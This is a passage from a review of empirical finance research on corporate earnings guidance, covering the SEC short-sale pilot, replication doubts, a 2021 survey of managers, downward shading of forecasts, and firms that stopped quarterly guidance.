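The effect is relative, because average ranges across all forecasts, good and bad, narrowed in both groups. For a $50 share, the average went from 9.3 to 8.2 cents at pilot firms and from 9.1 to 7.6 cents at control firms. This suggests that managers of pilot firms followed a general move towards narrower ranges more slowly, rather than simply becoming vaguer.

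The difference between the estimates for bad and good news is also not clearly significant, even though one estimate is statistically significant and the other is not. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent puts the difference at about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

Other results fit Li and Zhang's explanation. The effect was larger at smaller companies, at those with fewer analysts, and at those where the finance chief's share options gained more from a rise in the share price. When Li and Zhang repeated the test as if the experiment had begun in 2002, they found no effect. They also measured the readability of annual reports with an index based on word and sentence length. At pilot firms with poor earnings, the reports became 3.2% harder to read relative to those of control firms, while readability did not change at firms with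 good earnings. Li and Zhang describe this analysis as exploratory.

They also warn against treating the results as proof of selfishness. Managers who support the share price may be trying to keep the confidence of customers or lenders, which would benefit shareholders too. The experiment could at most show that managers use vagueness to protect the share price. Cheng and colleagues' study addresses personal gain more directly because it examines managers' own trades.

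### Doubts about what the experiment changed

Li and Zhang's explanation works only if the rule change mattered to managers, which Black and colleagues doubt. By 2005 the old rules delayed a short sale on the New York Stock Exchange by minutes, and about 40% of trading in Nasdaq companies took place on systems that did not apply them. Early studies found little or no effect on share prices or on the number of shares sold short, which is why the SEC abolished the rules.

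Even so, more than 60 papers credited the experiment with changes in how companies behaved, including their spending on research and on workplace safety. Black and colleagues examined the three explanations that these papers gave most often:

- **More short selling.** They compared short interest, which is the proportion of a company's shares that short sellers have sold and not yet bought back. It was no higher at pilot firms than at control firms before, during or after the experiment.
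- **Lower share prices.** They found no reliable difference in returns between the two groups. An earlier paper had reported a fall at small pilot firms, but this depended on how one defined "small", and it happened before the SEC had published the list of pilot firms.
- **Managers' fear of short sellers.** Managers might have changed their behaviour even if no attack ever came. Black and colleagues could not test this directly, so they searched the business press and read the letters that the SEC received. Of 23 comments from organisations on the original proposal, 20 were favourable, and no company outside the financial industry objected. By contrast, a 1993 proposal to make companies count employee share options as an expense drew more than 700 letters of opposition.

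Black and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out fear. Li and Zhang cite a 2008 survey by the New York Stock Exchange as evidence that executives knew and cared about the rules. But the survey came after the experiment ended, in the year of the financial crisis, when short selling had become a much bigger public issue.

Black and colleagues then re-examined four papers from leading journals. The papers had reported that pilot firms manipulated their accounts less, that small pilot firms invested less, that auditors charged pilot firms more, and that chief executives' wealth became less sensitive to the share price. Black and colleagues chose their sample and methods before running any tests, and found no support for the main claims of any of the four papers.

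When the replicators copied each paper's methods as closely as they could, two results became significant, but only just. Using the original data and code for the papers on accounts and audit fees, they reproduced the published figures, but small changes in method made the effects disappear. Only four of 142 versions of the test for manipulated accounts gave a significant result.

### How far the criticism reaches

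Li and Zhang's paper was not one of the four, so Black and colleagues did not show that its result disappears under other reasonable methods. But they have general doubts about all papers that report effects of the experiment on managers, companies or outsiders such as auditors, including Li and Zhang's. They exempt only studies of trading itself.

Li and Zhang can answer part of the criticism from Black and colleagues, who complain that most of these papers never tested how the experiment was supposed to work. Li and Zhang did test it, and found that share prices became more sensitive to bad-news guidance at pilot firms, significantly more so than at control firms. Black and colleagues did not test this. They looked at whether pilot firms' shares did worse overall, and relied on earlier studies that found no change in how quickly prices took in bad news. Prices could react more strongly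 to bad-news guidance without any lasting difference in returns or short interest.

But Li and Zhang's results share two features that made Black and colleagues suspicious of the papers they re-examined. The first is that the significant falls in precision came in the second half of the experiment, when managers who had feared short sellers in 2005 should have relaxed because short interest had not risen. Li and Zhang suggest that companies learned from one another. Consistent with this, pilot firms' guidance became vaguer in the second half if that of others in their industry had done so in the first, but this does not prove that they learned from one another.

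The rules ended for everyone in July 2007, so control firms should then have become as vague about bad news as pilot firms. Their precision did fall, but by less than pilot firms' precision had fallen earlier, and the gap between the groups did not close. Li and Zhang point out that the financial crisis was starting, which may have changed what managers wanted from their guidance. This is plausible, but the experiment's natural check still did not confirm the result.

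Reusing the same experiment so many times is also a problem, because about one test in twenty will pass the usual threshold even when there is no effect. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) counted 434 outcomes that researchers had tested with this experiment. The results for 219 passed the usual threshold, but only 21 to 33 remained significant after corrections for the number of tests.

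The corrections raise the required t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A single test needs 1.96. For this experiment, Heath and colleagues set the threshold at 3.07 for the earliest results, because the first paper alone had tested 28 outcomes, and higher for later ones. Li and Zhang's main result falls short, with a t-statistic of 2.37 using one measure of forecast news and 2.06 using another. A stricter threshold also rejects some real effects, so Li and Zhang may still be right, but chance could easily produce a result like theirs in such a large body of research.

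### More bad news from the same companies

Clinch, Li and Zhang (2019), a different Li and Zhang from those cited earlier, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about the same experiment in *Short Selling and Firms' Disclosure of Bad News*. They argue that short sellers make bad news harder to hide. If the news will reach the share price anyway, managers gain less by keeping quiet and run a greater risk of a lawsuit.

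The study found that pilot firms became about 5% more likely than control firms to issue a bad-news forecast, and issued such forecasts about two days earlier. The effects appeared only at companies that had issued more than three forecasts before the experiment. The experiment seems to have led regular forecasters to tell investors more, without leading other managers to start forecasting.

Li and Zhang had found no significant change in how often pilot firms forecast bad news. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because their estimate was also an increase. It implies odds about 13% higher, but is too uncertain to rule out no change.

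Both studies could be right, in which case managers under pressure gave more bad news but in vaguer terms. That would weaken Li and Zhang's evidence of motive. If pilot firms began to release bad news they would once have withheld, their earlier and later forecasts are not comparable. Managers may previously have kept quiet when they were least certain, and wide ranges would then be an honest description of what they knew.

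The study by Clinch and colleagues is open to the same general doubts as Li and Zhang's. It also relies on an earlier finding, which Black and colleagues could not reproduce, that short interest in pilot firms rose around the time of the announcement. It is therefore weak evidence that pressure makes managers more open, but it shows how easily researchers can draw opposite conclusions from this experiment.

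### Which test carries more weight

Li and Zhang have the better design in principle, because the SEC chose the pilot firms without regard to what their managers knew or wanted, whereas Cheng and colleagues had to rely on trades that managers chose to make. But random selection helps only if the treatment has an effect, and this one may have had very little. The change in precision was also modest, came late and did not fade when the difference in rules ended.

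Cheng and colleagues' study deserves more weight. Managers clearly gain from a high price when they sell and a low price when they buy, so they certainly had an incentive. Their prediction was also less likely to hold by chance, because the effect had to change direction depending on whether the news was good or bad and whether managers were buying or selling. The evidence is not proof, because managers may have traded in response to price movements rather than planned their guidance around the trade.

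## What a missed forecast costs: a survey of 357 managers

Managers have a reason to avoid exact forecasts only if they lose something when a forecast fails. Share prices and trading records give indirect evidence of this loss. Call, Hribar and colleagues (2023) asked managers about it directly in *Corporate Managers’ Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance*.

In June 2021 the researchers emailed the survey to 3,643 people at 3,606 companies listed in the United States. They received 357 replies, a response rate of 9.8%, and later interviewed nine of the managers. About 64% of those who replied were investor relations officers, who handle a company's dealings with shareholders and analysts, and 23% were finance chiefs. The companies that replied were larger and more profitable than those that did not, and more likely to issue guidance.

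Managers answered most questions on a scale from 0 to 6. In the percentages below, "very likely" or "very concerned" means an answer of 5 or 6.

The managers reported what they believed would happen, and some may have wanted to present themselves well. Call and colleagues add that managers who have never faced a lawsuit over disappointing earnings may underestimate the danger. The questions about missed forecasts went only to managers whose companies still forecast earnings, and 123 of them answered. That excluded companies that had missed badly and then stopped giving guidance, so the survey may understate the damage from the worst misses.

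### What managers expect after a miss

Call and colleagues asked managers what would happen if earnings came in below the lower bound of their company's latest guidance. The table lists the main answers.

| Consequence | Very likely | Not at all likely |
|---|---|---|
| Later guidance is less credible | 70% | 3% |
| Analysts scrutinise the company more | 59% | 1% |
| The share price falls significantly | 56% | 3% |
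| The board scrutinises managers more | 41% | 11% |
| Hedge funds apply more pressure | 37% | 16% |
| Mutual funds apply more pressure | 24% | 23% |
| Activist shareholders target the company | 11% | 37% |
| Somebody sues | 10% | 46% |
| Analysts stop covering the company | 5% | 66% |

Managers worry most about whether investors will believe the next forecast. One said that meeting guidance "is all about credibility and delivering on your promise to the markets". Others thought that a miss could suggest they did not fully understand their own business.

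The price fall is harder to interpret because earnings that fall short of guidance often fall short of analysts' forecasts too, and the shares would drop on that news even if the company had never issued a forecast. The survey did not ask managers to separate the effects of missing their own forecast from the effects of a bad quarter. Lost credibility is the only item in the table that clearly depends on having made a forecast.

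Some 79% of managers said it was very important for quarterly earnings to meet the company's latest guidance, compared with 62% for the analyst consensus and 59% for earnings in the same quarter of the previous year. An earlier survey by Graham et al. (2005), which did not include guidance as an option, found that the two most important benchmarks were the previous year's earnings and the consensus. Call and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have rated guidance more highly because the whole survey was about it.

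### Fear of lawsuits at companies that do not forecast

Choi and colleagues explained wide ranges mainly by the risk of lawsuits, but managers who issue guidance seem fairly relaxed about that risk. Only 9% were very concerned that guidance would expose the company to shareholder lawsuits, and 36% were not at all concerned. Among the 59 managers whose companies issue no guidance, 47% said they would be very concerned. These managers were also more worried about missing a forecast (59%, compared with 41% of managers who issue guidance).

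Fear may keep these companies from issuing guidance, but other differences between them and companies that issue it could explain both the fear and the lack of guidance. They are smaller, less profitable and more indebted, and about half are in financial services. Their managers also see less to gain, with 25% saying they would very much expect guidance to help them manage analysts' expectations, compared with 79% of managers who already issue it. People tend to justify choices they have already made, so some of the managers' fear may result from their decision not to issue guidance.

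Experience could also matter, because only managers who issue forecasts can learn firsthand that a miss doesn't always lead to a lawsuit. Call and colleagues used a standard measure of legal risk to identify the companies most likely to be sued. Even at those companies, only 11% of managers who issue guidance were very concerned about lawsuits.

These answers weaken but do not refute the idea that managers give vague guidance mainly because they fear lawsuits. Managers may feel safe from lawsuits because they already word their forecasts cautiously, or because the 1995 safe harbour works as Congress intended.

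### Shading instead of widening

Managers can also avoid a miss by shading their guidance down. In the earlier example, where they expected EPS of $3.00, a range of $2.95 to $3.05 gave them a 31% chance of a miss. Moving this ten-cent range down to $2.85 to $2.95 cuts that chance to 7%. A range centred on $3.00 would have to be thirty cents wide to give the same protection.

| Guidance | Width | Miss | Result inside the range | Result above the range |
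|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.95 to $3.05 | 10 cents | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| $2.85 to $2.95 | 10 cents | 7% | 24% | 69% |
| $2.85 to $3.15 | 30 cents | 7% | 87% | 7% |

The shaded range is as precise as the honest one by either measure, and it is just as falsifiable. A study that measured only the width of ranges would not detect the shading.

Many managers say their company's public range is low relative to their internal projection. In the survey, 36% said their internal projection was very likely to be in the upper half of the public range, and 24% said it was very likely to be above the range. Only 3% said the lower half, and 3% said below the range. Call and colleagues add the first two figures to get 60%, but managers rated each position separately, so a few may have been counted twice.

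The main reason managers gave for conservative guidance was to leave room for an unexpected downturn, and 46% said this completely explained why their company would issue it. A quarter said the same about wanting analysts to publish forecasts that the company could beat. One manager with an internal budget of $3.00 a share would start by guiding to $2.90 and raise the figure a little each quarter. By the end of the year, the guidance would be $2.97, and the company could beat it by three cents.

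Records of actual forecasts are consistent with the survey. Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker (2013), in *Does the midpoint of range earnings forecasts represent managers’ expectations?*, compared 30,106 range forecasts of quarterly earnings from 1996 to 2010 with the earnings later reported. Earnings came in above the range 41.4% of the time and below it 13.5% of the time. The typical result was at the upper bound.

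Shading became more common after 2001. From 1996 to 2001, the typical result was at the midpoint of the range, as one would expect from honest ranges, and 21.5% of results were above the range. From 2002 to 2010, the typical result was at the upper bound, and 45.7% were above the range. The share of misses fell only slightly, from 15.4% to 13.1%. Ciconte and colleagues point to Regulation Fair Disclosure, which stopped managers from lowering analysts' expectations in private. They also suggest that the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002 made it riskier to reach a target by manipulating the accounts.

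A pattern of pleasant surprises could also arise if managers gave honest guidance and then inflated the reported earnings. To test this, Ciconte and colleagues examined 4,093 cases in which a company issued at least two ranges for the same quarter. On average, the first came about 110 days before the earnings announcement and the last about 45 days before. The later ranges were more pessimistic, even though managers knew more by then and honest ranges should have been better centred on the result. Manipulated accounts cannot explain the difference, because both ranges were forecasts of the same reported figure.

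### Who sees through a shaded forecast

Shading guidance works only if somebody takes it at face value. Analysts did so in the later period. After a company issued a range, their consensus settled close to the midpoint, although results were typically at the upper bound. Tang, Zarowin and Zhang (2015), in *How do analysts interpret management range forecasts?*, found that analysts gave significantly more weight to the lower bound than to the upper, which would make their forecasts even easier to beat. Ciconte and colleagues suspect that some analysts go along with the bias to stay on good terms with managers.

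Investors were harder to fool, and in the later years they priced shares as if managers who gave a range expected the result to be at its upper bound. Average returns were clearly negative only when even the upper bound was below the consensus. If investors routinely add a few cents to guidance, they will do the same when a manager stops shading it, and the result will disappoint them. This may be one reason the practice persists even though investors have noticed it.

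Shading guidance downward can also lower the share price on the day of the forecast. Rees and Twedt (2010), in *The stock price effects from downward earnings guidance versus beating analysts’ forecasts*, compared this drop with the reward for beating expectations later. Their findings challenge the view that managers do best by ensuring a positive surprise.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Managers who shade their guidance know it is cautious, yet they are very confident that it will hold. Call and colleagues asked 126 managers how likely earnings were to land inside the range that the company issues at the start of a period, and the average answer was 78.5%. In the same companies' past guidance, earnings had landed inside the first range only 31.2% of the time (35% for quarterly forecasts and 21% for annual ones).

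If errors are normal and centred on the middle of the range, then by the formula from the earlier example, a range that contains 31.2% of results extends 0.40 standard deviations either side of its midpoint, and one that contains 78.5% extends 1.24. The ranges would have to be about three times as wide to justify the managers' confidence. With a standard deviation of $0.10, they would be 25 cents wide instead of 8.

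Shading complicates this calculation because managers deliberately centre the range away from the result they expect. If they expect $3.00 and issue a range of $2.85 to $2.95, the result will fall inside it only 24% of the time, even if they judge their own uncertainty perfectly. Lowering the bottom of the range would not fix this, since the result would still be above $2.95 in 69% of cases.

Among managers who put the chance of success at 70% or more, about 55% of their companies' results were above the range, 28% inside it and 17% below it, weighted by the number of managers at each confidence level. In the $3.00 example, a range of about $2.90 to $2.99 would produce those shares. A centred range with a 78.5% chance of success would run from about $2.88 to $3.12. That is roughly three times as wide, but nearly all the extra width is at the top. Most of these managers' mistakes therefore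 came from underestimating how good results might be.

Some managers may have taken the question to mean how likely they were to avoid a miss. Among those who put the chance at 70% or more, the average answer was about 85%, and their results reached at least the lower bound about 83% of the time, so on that reading their estimates were close to correct on average. That reading would also explain why 24% of managers thought their internal projection was very likely to be above the range, while only 11% put the chance of landing inside it at 50% or less. If errors are roughly symmetrical, a manager who expects to finish above the range must put the chance of landing inside it at 50% or less.

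But some managers read the question differently. Where managers put the chance at 60% or less, results landed inside the range 9% of the time and above it 75% of the time. These managers seem to have expected to beat their guidance and answered accordingly.

A broader sample provides better evidence of false precision. Hribar, Huseman and Melessa (2016), in *Implied Confidence in Management Range Forecasts*, point out that a range comes with no stated probability, so readers cannot tell whether managers expect it to hold nine times in ten or one time in three. Call and colleagues report that, in a later version of that study, only about 30% of results fell within ranges issued more than 30 days before the quarter ended. Results were as likely to be above the range as below it.

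Companies generally setting their forecasts low cannot explain that record, because results would then land above the range. A mixture of cautious and over-optimistic companies could produce it. But unless managers privately expect results to usually fall outside their ranges, which hardly fits their survey answers, many publish narrower ranges than their knowledge allows. In Davidson and colleagues' sample, capital spending fell outside its forecast range about as often.

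This is a problem for the view that managers avoid targets they could miss. If their main aim were to avoid visible errors, their ranges would usually contain the result. They seem to care much more about falling below the range than about being wrong, and they accept falling below it about one time in six.

### Jobs and bonuses

In the survey, 41% of managers thought that a miss would very likely bring more scrutiny from the board. Lee, Matsunaga and Park (2012), in *Management Forecast Accuracy and CEO Turnover*, found that when a company was performing badly, its chief executive was more likely to leave if the company's forecasts had been far from the results, whether earnings were above or below the forecast. The link was concentrated among less entrenched chief executives, whom the board could remove more easily.

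Lee and colleagues conclude that boards treat accurate forecasts as a sign that a chief executive can anticipate events and respond to them. If so, a wide range offers little protection, at least when the board compares the result with the midpoint. Guiding far too low is also risky, because a chief executive who forecasts $2.90 and reports $3.40 may look as out of touch as one who reports $2.40. Guiding a few cents low should do no harm.

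Businesses in turmoil tend to have large forecast errors and to replace their leaders often, so the errors may not be why chief executives lose their jobs. Errors mattered mainly for executives whom the board could remove, which is some evidence against this explanation, because turmoil would affect entrenched executives' forecasts too. Even so, the link between errors and job loss depends on poor performance, which suggests that boards hold bad forecasts against an executive who is already in trouble.

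Evidence from executive pay is weaker. Hui and Matsunaga (2015), in *Are CEOs and CFOs Rewarded for Disclosure Quality?*, found that the annual bonuses of chief executives and finance chiefs rose and fell with the quality of their company's disclosure. The link was stronger at fast-growing companies, at companies with stronger governance, and for executives with smaller incentives from shares and options. But the measure of quality combined the accuracy of the company's own forecasts with features of analysts' forecasts, so the result does not show how much a manager gains from accurate guidance alone.

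Several managers also told Call and colleagues that employees' pay depended partly, through bonuses, on performance against guidance, and that publishing an unrealistic number would be unfair to staff. This gives a company another reason to choose a target it expects to beat.

If penalties encourage accuracy, guidance should be more biased where managers are penalised less for errors. Lohmeier and Mohrschladt report this pattern in *A Catering Theory of Earnings Guidance*. Guidance was most biased where managers faced small penalties for inaccuracy, and managers whose investors had suffered poor returns tended to issue forecasts that were too optimistic. Baginski, Campbell and colleagues (2022) found a related weakness in these penalties. Managers' forecasts repeatedly treated the latest earnings surprise as more temporary than it was, in ways that made the managers look more able, mostly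 where outsiders would struggle to recognise the bias.

Hribar told the University of Iowa that the pressure to meet a forecast may also lead chief executives to manipulate earnings. Among managers in the 2021 survey who issue guidance, fewer than 6% were very concerned that it would affect their company's reporting decisions. Managers would be unlikely to admit to manipulating earnings, so their answers offer little reassurance.

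### Reputations built on frequent forecasts

Bhojraj, Libby and Yang (2012), in *Guidance Frequency and Guidance Properties*, argue that some companies deliberately build a reputation for openness by forecasting often. If they are right, the threat of losing that reputation after a missed forecast should make these companies more careful than companies that forecast occasionally.

They found that frequent forecasters gave earlier, more accurate and more specific guidance, with less optimistic bias. Frequent forecasters were also more willing to publish good and bad news, while occasional forecasters were more likely to issue guidance only when the news was bad. The finding on specificity is less reliable than the one on accuracy because it rests on counting point forecasts as the most specific form.

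Companies that frequently issued forecasts also had more institutional shareholders, fewer reported weaknesses in their financial controls and more satisfied customers. They were more likely to appear on Fortune's list of the best companies to work for. *Does Company Reputation Matter for Voluntary Disclosure Quality?* (2024) reports that companies with better reputations, measured using Fortune's list of the most admired companies, were more likely to issue earnings forecasts and issued them more often.

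One objection is that well-run companies find it easier to forecast because they have better information systems and steadier profits. They can therefore publish exact guidance at less risk, and their good reputations may have little to do with it. Bhojraj and colleagues tried to account for differences between companies, but customer satisfaction and sound financial controls seem at least as likely to be signs of good management as results of frequent guidance.

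Bhojraj and colleagues' comparison of each company with its own past is more informative. As companies gained experience, their guidance became more accurate, less optimistic, more specific and more timely. The researchers interpret this as learning, since managers get quick and clear feedback on every forecast. Companies that stopped forecasting drop out of this comparison and may have learned the least, although the study adjusts statistically for the choice to issue guidance.

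An organisation's experience affects how one reads its precise targets, because repeated checking may have taught its managers how much they can predict. An organisation setting its first exact target has had no such training.

### Silence after a bad outcome

Few managers in the survey said a missed forecast would make them stop forecasting. Only 7% said that damage to the company's reputation from a miss would be very likely to make them suspend or end guidance, and 3% said the same of a fall in the share price. Only 4% named expected poor performance, while 60% named a more uncertain business environment.

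Managers' behavior looks different in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Feng and Koch, 2010), which studied how managers adjusted their quarterly guidance after earlier forecasts. They were less likely to issue guidance for a given year if past forecasts had been too optimistic or had ended in disappointing earnings. The same was true if past guidance had failed to move analysts' expectations or to narrow the gap between what managers and investors knew. Companies that kept giving guidance changed its precision and the number of quarters for which they gave it.

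Several explanations could reconcile the two. The survey reached managers whose companies had kept forecasting, and they may differ from those who stopped. People are also poor at predicting how they would react to a failure. Uncertainty is a more respectable reason to give than embarrassment, but it may also be the true one, because a manager who has just missed a forecast has learned that the business is hard to predict.

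Companies cut back on disclosure more clearly after lawsuits. In *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) examined companies involved in 827 class actions over their disclosures between 1996 and 2005 and found that these companies told investors less afterwards. They conclude that litigation encourages companies to make fewer statements for which others may later hold them to account. *Discussion of ‘shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior’* (2009) accepts that both the amount and the precision of disclosure fell, but questions what one can infer from the decline.

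The mere threat of a lawsuit can have the opposite effect. Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei studied legal changes that made lawsuits more or less likely. According to JD Supra's summary, companies issued more forecasts when they expected the risk of a lawsuit to rise and fewer when they expected it to fall. An early forecast can help a company defend itself against accusations of hiding bad news. After a lawsuit, managers may see their earlier statements mainly as evidence used against them.

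There is little evidence that companies that keep forecasting make their guidance vaguer. Hayward and Fitza found slightly narrower ranges after a miss, and even in the first months of the pandemic, only 6% of managers in the survey said they had widened their guidance. Setting guidance low is usually more attractive. It makes a miss less likely without making the managers look unsure, and boards and investors are unlikely to punish a company for beating its guidance by a few cents. But the more investors expect a company to beat its guidance, the less a low target protects it.

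## Firms that stopped quarterly guidance between 2000 and 2006

On December 13, 2002, Coca-Cola announced that it would no longer give quarterly or annual EPS guidance. Its chief executive, Douglas Daft, said that short-term guidance prevented "a more meaningful focus on the strategic initiatives" that build a business. Knowledge at Wharton's *Coke Quarterly Estimates and the Numbers Game* also quotes him as saying that the company was comfortable measuring its progress "as we achieve it" instead of setting and meeting public forecasts. Coca-Cola would still report its earnings, but it would no longer publish an EPS forecast that they could miss.

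Coca-Cola had no obvious failure to hide when it stopped giving earnings guidance. Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang (2005), in *Earnings Guidance and Managerial Myopia*, describe it as known for consistently meeting expectations. According to Just Drinks (2002), the company denied that its business had worsened and said it was comfortable with analysts' forecasts for 2003, which ranged from $1.90 to $1.99 a share. Lashinsky (2002), in *The Coke revolution*, found it amusing that the company gave guidance while renouncing it, and thought this had helped keep the share price steady on a day when the market fell. Coca-Cola was the largest company to have given up guidance by then, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Business & Finance* column. The investor Warren Buffett, who shared its view of guidance, sat on its board.

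### The case against quarterly guidance

Critics argue that quarterly guidance makes managers sacrifice long-term value to meet their forecasts. Suppose a company with 100 million shares has forecast EPS of $1.00 for the quarter but is heading for $0.98. Ignoring tax, it is $2 million short, and it can make up the difference by postponing $2 million of research. Accounting rules treat research spending as an immediate expense, so postponing it raises profit at once, while any damage appears years later.

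In 2006 the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, and the Business Roundtable Institute for Corporate Ethics called on companies to end quarterly guidance and give better long-term information instead. Warren Buffett and Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, argued in 2018 that companies held back on hiring and research to meet quarterly forecasts that commodity prices, stock markets and even the weather could upset. Critics also complain that guidance attracts short-term investors and takes up managers' time (García Osma et al., 2022, *Quarterly earnings guidance and real earnings management*).

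The argument works only if managers care about today's share price and believe investors will reward the company for meeting a target without asking how it did so. It also assumes that guidance adds to the pressure on managers. Analysts publish forecasts whether or not the company does, and a company that gives guidance can use it to lower an unrealistic consensus forecast instead of cutting research to meet it. *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management* offers some evidence against the critics on a related point, reporting that guidance either has no effect on the manipulation of accounting estimates or reduces it.

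If firms stop guidance to escape short-term pressure, they should have patient shareholders and invest more afterwards, and their recent results should have little effect on the decision to stop. Firms that stop to avoid embarrassment should have done badly beforehand, and they have no particular reason to invest more or to replace the guidance with other information.

### Who stopped, and what they had missed

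Two months after Coca-Cola's announcement, Boston Globe columnist Charles Stein wrote that the companies giving up guidance had all performed poorly for years. Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal tested that view in *Is Silence Golden?* (2006), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2011. They searched press releases and transcripts of analyst calls from October 2000 to January 2006 and found 96 firms that had publicly renounced quarterly guidance. Of these, 72 gave up guidance altogether and 24 switched to annual guidance only. They excluded firms that had only suspended guidance until the outlook became clearer, as many did in 2020.

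The table compares averages for the 75 firms with complete data and for 901 firms that continued to give quarterly guidance.

| Before the decision | Stopped | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Share return over the past year, relative to the market | −10% | +17% |
| Quarters with a loss, past two years | 30% | 23% |
| Quarters that met or beat the consensus, past two years | 80% | 84% |
| Shares that institutions owned | 58% | 68% |
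| Shares that the largest public pension funds owned | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Shares that holders of more than 5% owned | 38% | 39% |

The two groups differ most clearly in their share returns. Their rates of meeting or beating analysts' consensus forecasts differ by only four percentage points on average, and the medians are the same. When Chen and colleagues controlled for other factors, poor share returns still predicted stopping, while the evidence that losses and missed forecasts did so was weaker.

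Pension funds and large shareholders (those with more than 5%) did not hold larger stakes in the firms that stopped guidance than in those that continued. Both tend to hold shares for a long time, so their stakes should have been larger if the firms were responding to patient investors. The test is crude, because a large shareholder could be a founder or a hedge fund. Firms with fewer analysts and fewer institutional shareholders were more likely to stop, presumably because less of their audience wanted guidance.

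Most firms that stop quarterly guidance do not announce it. Houston, Lev and Tucker (2008), in *To Guide or Not to Guide?*, looked for firms that had forecast quarterly earnings in at least three of four consecutive quarters and then in none of the next four. They checked news reports as well as a database of forecasts, and found that 94 of the 353 firms that seemed to have stopped had not. Their final sample contained 676 firms that continued and 222 that stopped between 2002 and early 2005, of which only 26 had announced the change.

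Firms that stopped quarterly guidance had met or beaten analysts' consensus forecast 69.2% of the time, compared with 83.3% for firms that continued, according to the researchers' article for NYU Stern. Losses, falling earnings and missed forecasts became more common as firms neared the quarter in which they stopped. The coefficients in Houston and colleagues' equation imply that one additional miss in the previous four quarters raised the odds of stopping by about 55%, if nothing else changed.

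Firms were also more likely to stop if their earnings were about to fall, if few companies in their industry gave guidance, or if analysts disagreed widely about their profits. A recent or announced change of chief executive or chief financial officer multiplied the odds of stopping by about 2.6.

Houston and colleagues tested whether firms that had met their own latest forecasts less often were more likely to stop guidance. The estimate pointed in that direction but was not significant. This fits poorly with the idea that firms stop because outsiders have seen them miss their own targets. Firms that stop guidance also still face the analyst consensus every quarter, which is the benchmark they had been missing most visibly.

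Missing analysts' forecasts is hard to separate from missing the company's own, since analysts usually set theirs close to the company's. Feng and Koch, using a different design, found that managers forecast less often after their own forecasts had proved too optimistic. Individual cases can be clearer. Houston and colleagues quote a 2006 Forbes report that the computer maker Dell had missed its own revenue forecasts in three of the previous four quarters. Dell then stopped giving quarterly guidance, arguing that its competitors did not give any either.

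As with wide ranges, it is hard to tell whether a firm that stopped guidance was protecting itself or was honestly uncertain. Houston and colleagues found that missed forecasts and disagreement among analysts each predicted stopping even when the other was held constant. Uncertainty therefore seems to be a reason firms stopped, but not the only one.

### What investors made of the announcement

Chen and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 4.8% over the three days around the announcement, after controlling for any earnings surprise released at the same time. About two thirds of the firms had negative returns. If investors had agreed that guidance was destroying value, prices should have risen.

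This figure reflects more than the decision to stop guidance. Of the 73 firms in the test, 54 announced the decision together with their quarterly results, and some also cut their forecast for the coming period in the same release. Share prices fell most at firms where analysts then made the largest cuts to their next-quarter earnings forecasts. Investors seem largely to have treated the decision, correctly, as a sign of worse results to come. Some of the fall remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for the change in analysts' forecasts, but those forecasts covered only the next quarter, and investors may have been worried about later ones.

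Firms that said they stopped guidance to focus on the long term lost less, and so did firms with a good record of meeting analysts' forecasts. The first result held after controls for past performance, which suggests that investors found the stated reason at least partly believable.

A firm that stops giving guidance without announcing it avoids an announcement-day fall in its share price, and investors may be slow to recognize what its silence implies. Zhou and Zhou (2020), in *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, found that firms that gave no guidance went on to report worse earnings, and that their shares returned −0.41% around the next earnings announcement. If investors had fully understood the silence, share prices would already have reflected the bad news.

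Chen and colleagues ask why managers stopped giving guidance, given the reaction. Managers may not have expected it, particularly those who followed Coca-Cola within weeks. They may also have expected to do even worse by continuing. In an earlier survey, finance chiefs considered missing their own guidance worse than giving none. Nobody can observe how the same firms would have fared if they had kept giving guidance and missed it.

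### What changed afterwards

Houston and colleagues found that firms that stopped quarterly guidance did not increase their combined spending on research and capital projects relative to firms that continued it. They compared long-term investment in the two years after firms stopped with the year before, adjusting for the normal level in each industry. Firms that stopped to escape short-term pressure should have invested more afterward.

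Research spending alone did rise, by about 0.14% of assets a quarter, among firms that did any research. But the increase was no longer statistically significant when Houston and colleagues used a method less sensitive to extreme cases, or a different industry benchmark. Firms that had announced the decision to stop guidance showed no increase, although they were the ones that had told investors about their long-term plans.

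Supporters of stopping guidance had also expected firms to replace it with better information about their strategy. Chen and colleagues counted the words in earnings press releases and found that, after adjusting for the time of year and the firm's performance, the releases became longer. Houston and colleagues counted statements about the future, other than earnings and sales forecasts, in press releases, quarterly filings and calls with analysts. Of 97 firms, 46 made fewer such statements than before, 30 made more and 21 made the same number, and the average firm made about one fewer.

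The samples differ, since Chen and colleagues studied only firms that announced their decision to stop guidance. But the findings are also compatible, because a press release can become longer while containing less information about the future. Houston and colleagues' count is the better test of whether firms replaced the guidance they had withdrawn, although it gives equal weight to vague and useful remarks.

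Both studies found that analysts disagreed more and made larger errors after guidance ended, compared with firms that continued it. The effects were modest, at about 1 cent of extra disagreement and 1.5 cents of extra error for a $50 share in Houston and colleagues' estimates. Chen and colleagues found no unusual change in the volatility of the shares, despite managers' fears. Palmon, Peng and Yezegel, in *Earnings guidance stoppage and the value of financial analysts’ research*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to changes in analysts' recommendations after firms stopped, apparently because investors relied more on analysts.

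The best evidence for firms' stated reason for stopping comes from their shareholders. After firms stopped quarterly guidance, the proportion of long-term institutions among their investors rose and the proportion of short-term institutions fell. Investors also put more weight on long-term earnings when they valued these firms, and responded more to changes in analysts' long-term forecasts. Chen and colleagues looked at ownership before the decision, so their findings do not contradict these. Stopping guidance may therefore have brought firms more patient investors even if they had stopped for another reason. However, Houston and colleagues found no clear evidence that managers responded to this patience by investing more.

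### Frequent guiders and research spending

Cheng and colleagues asked whether companies that often give guidance behave more short-sightedly. They ranked 989 companies within their industries by how often they gave quarterly guidance from 2001 to 2003. The top third, whom they called dedicated guiders, gave guidance in an average of 9.7 of the 12 quarters, compared with 1.1 for the bottom third.

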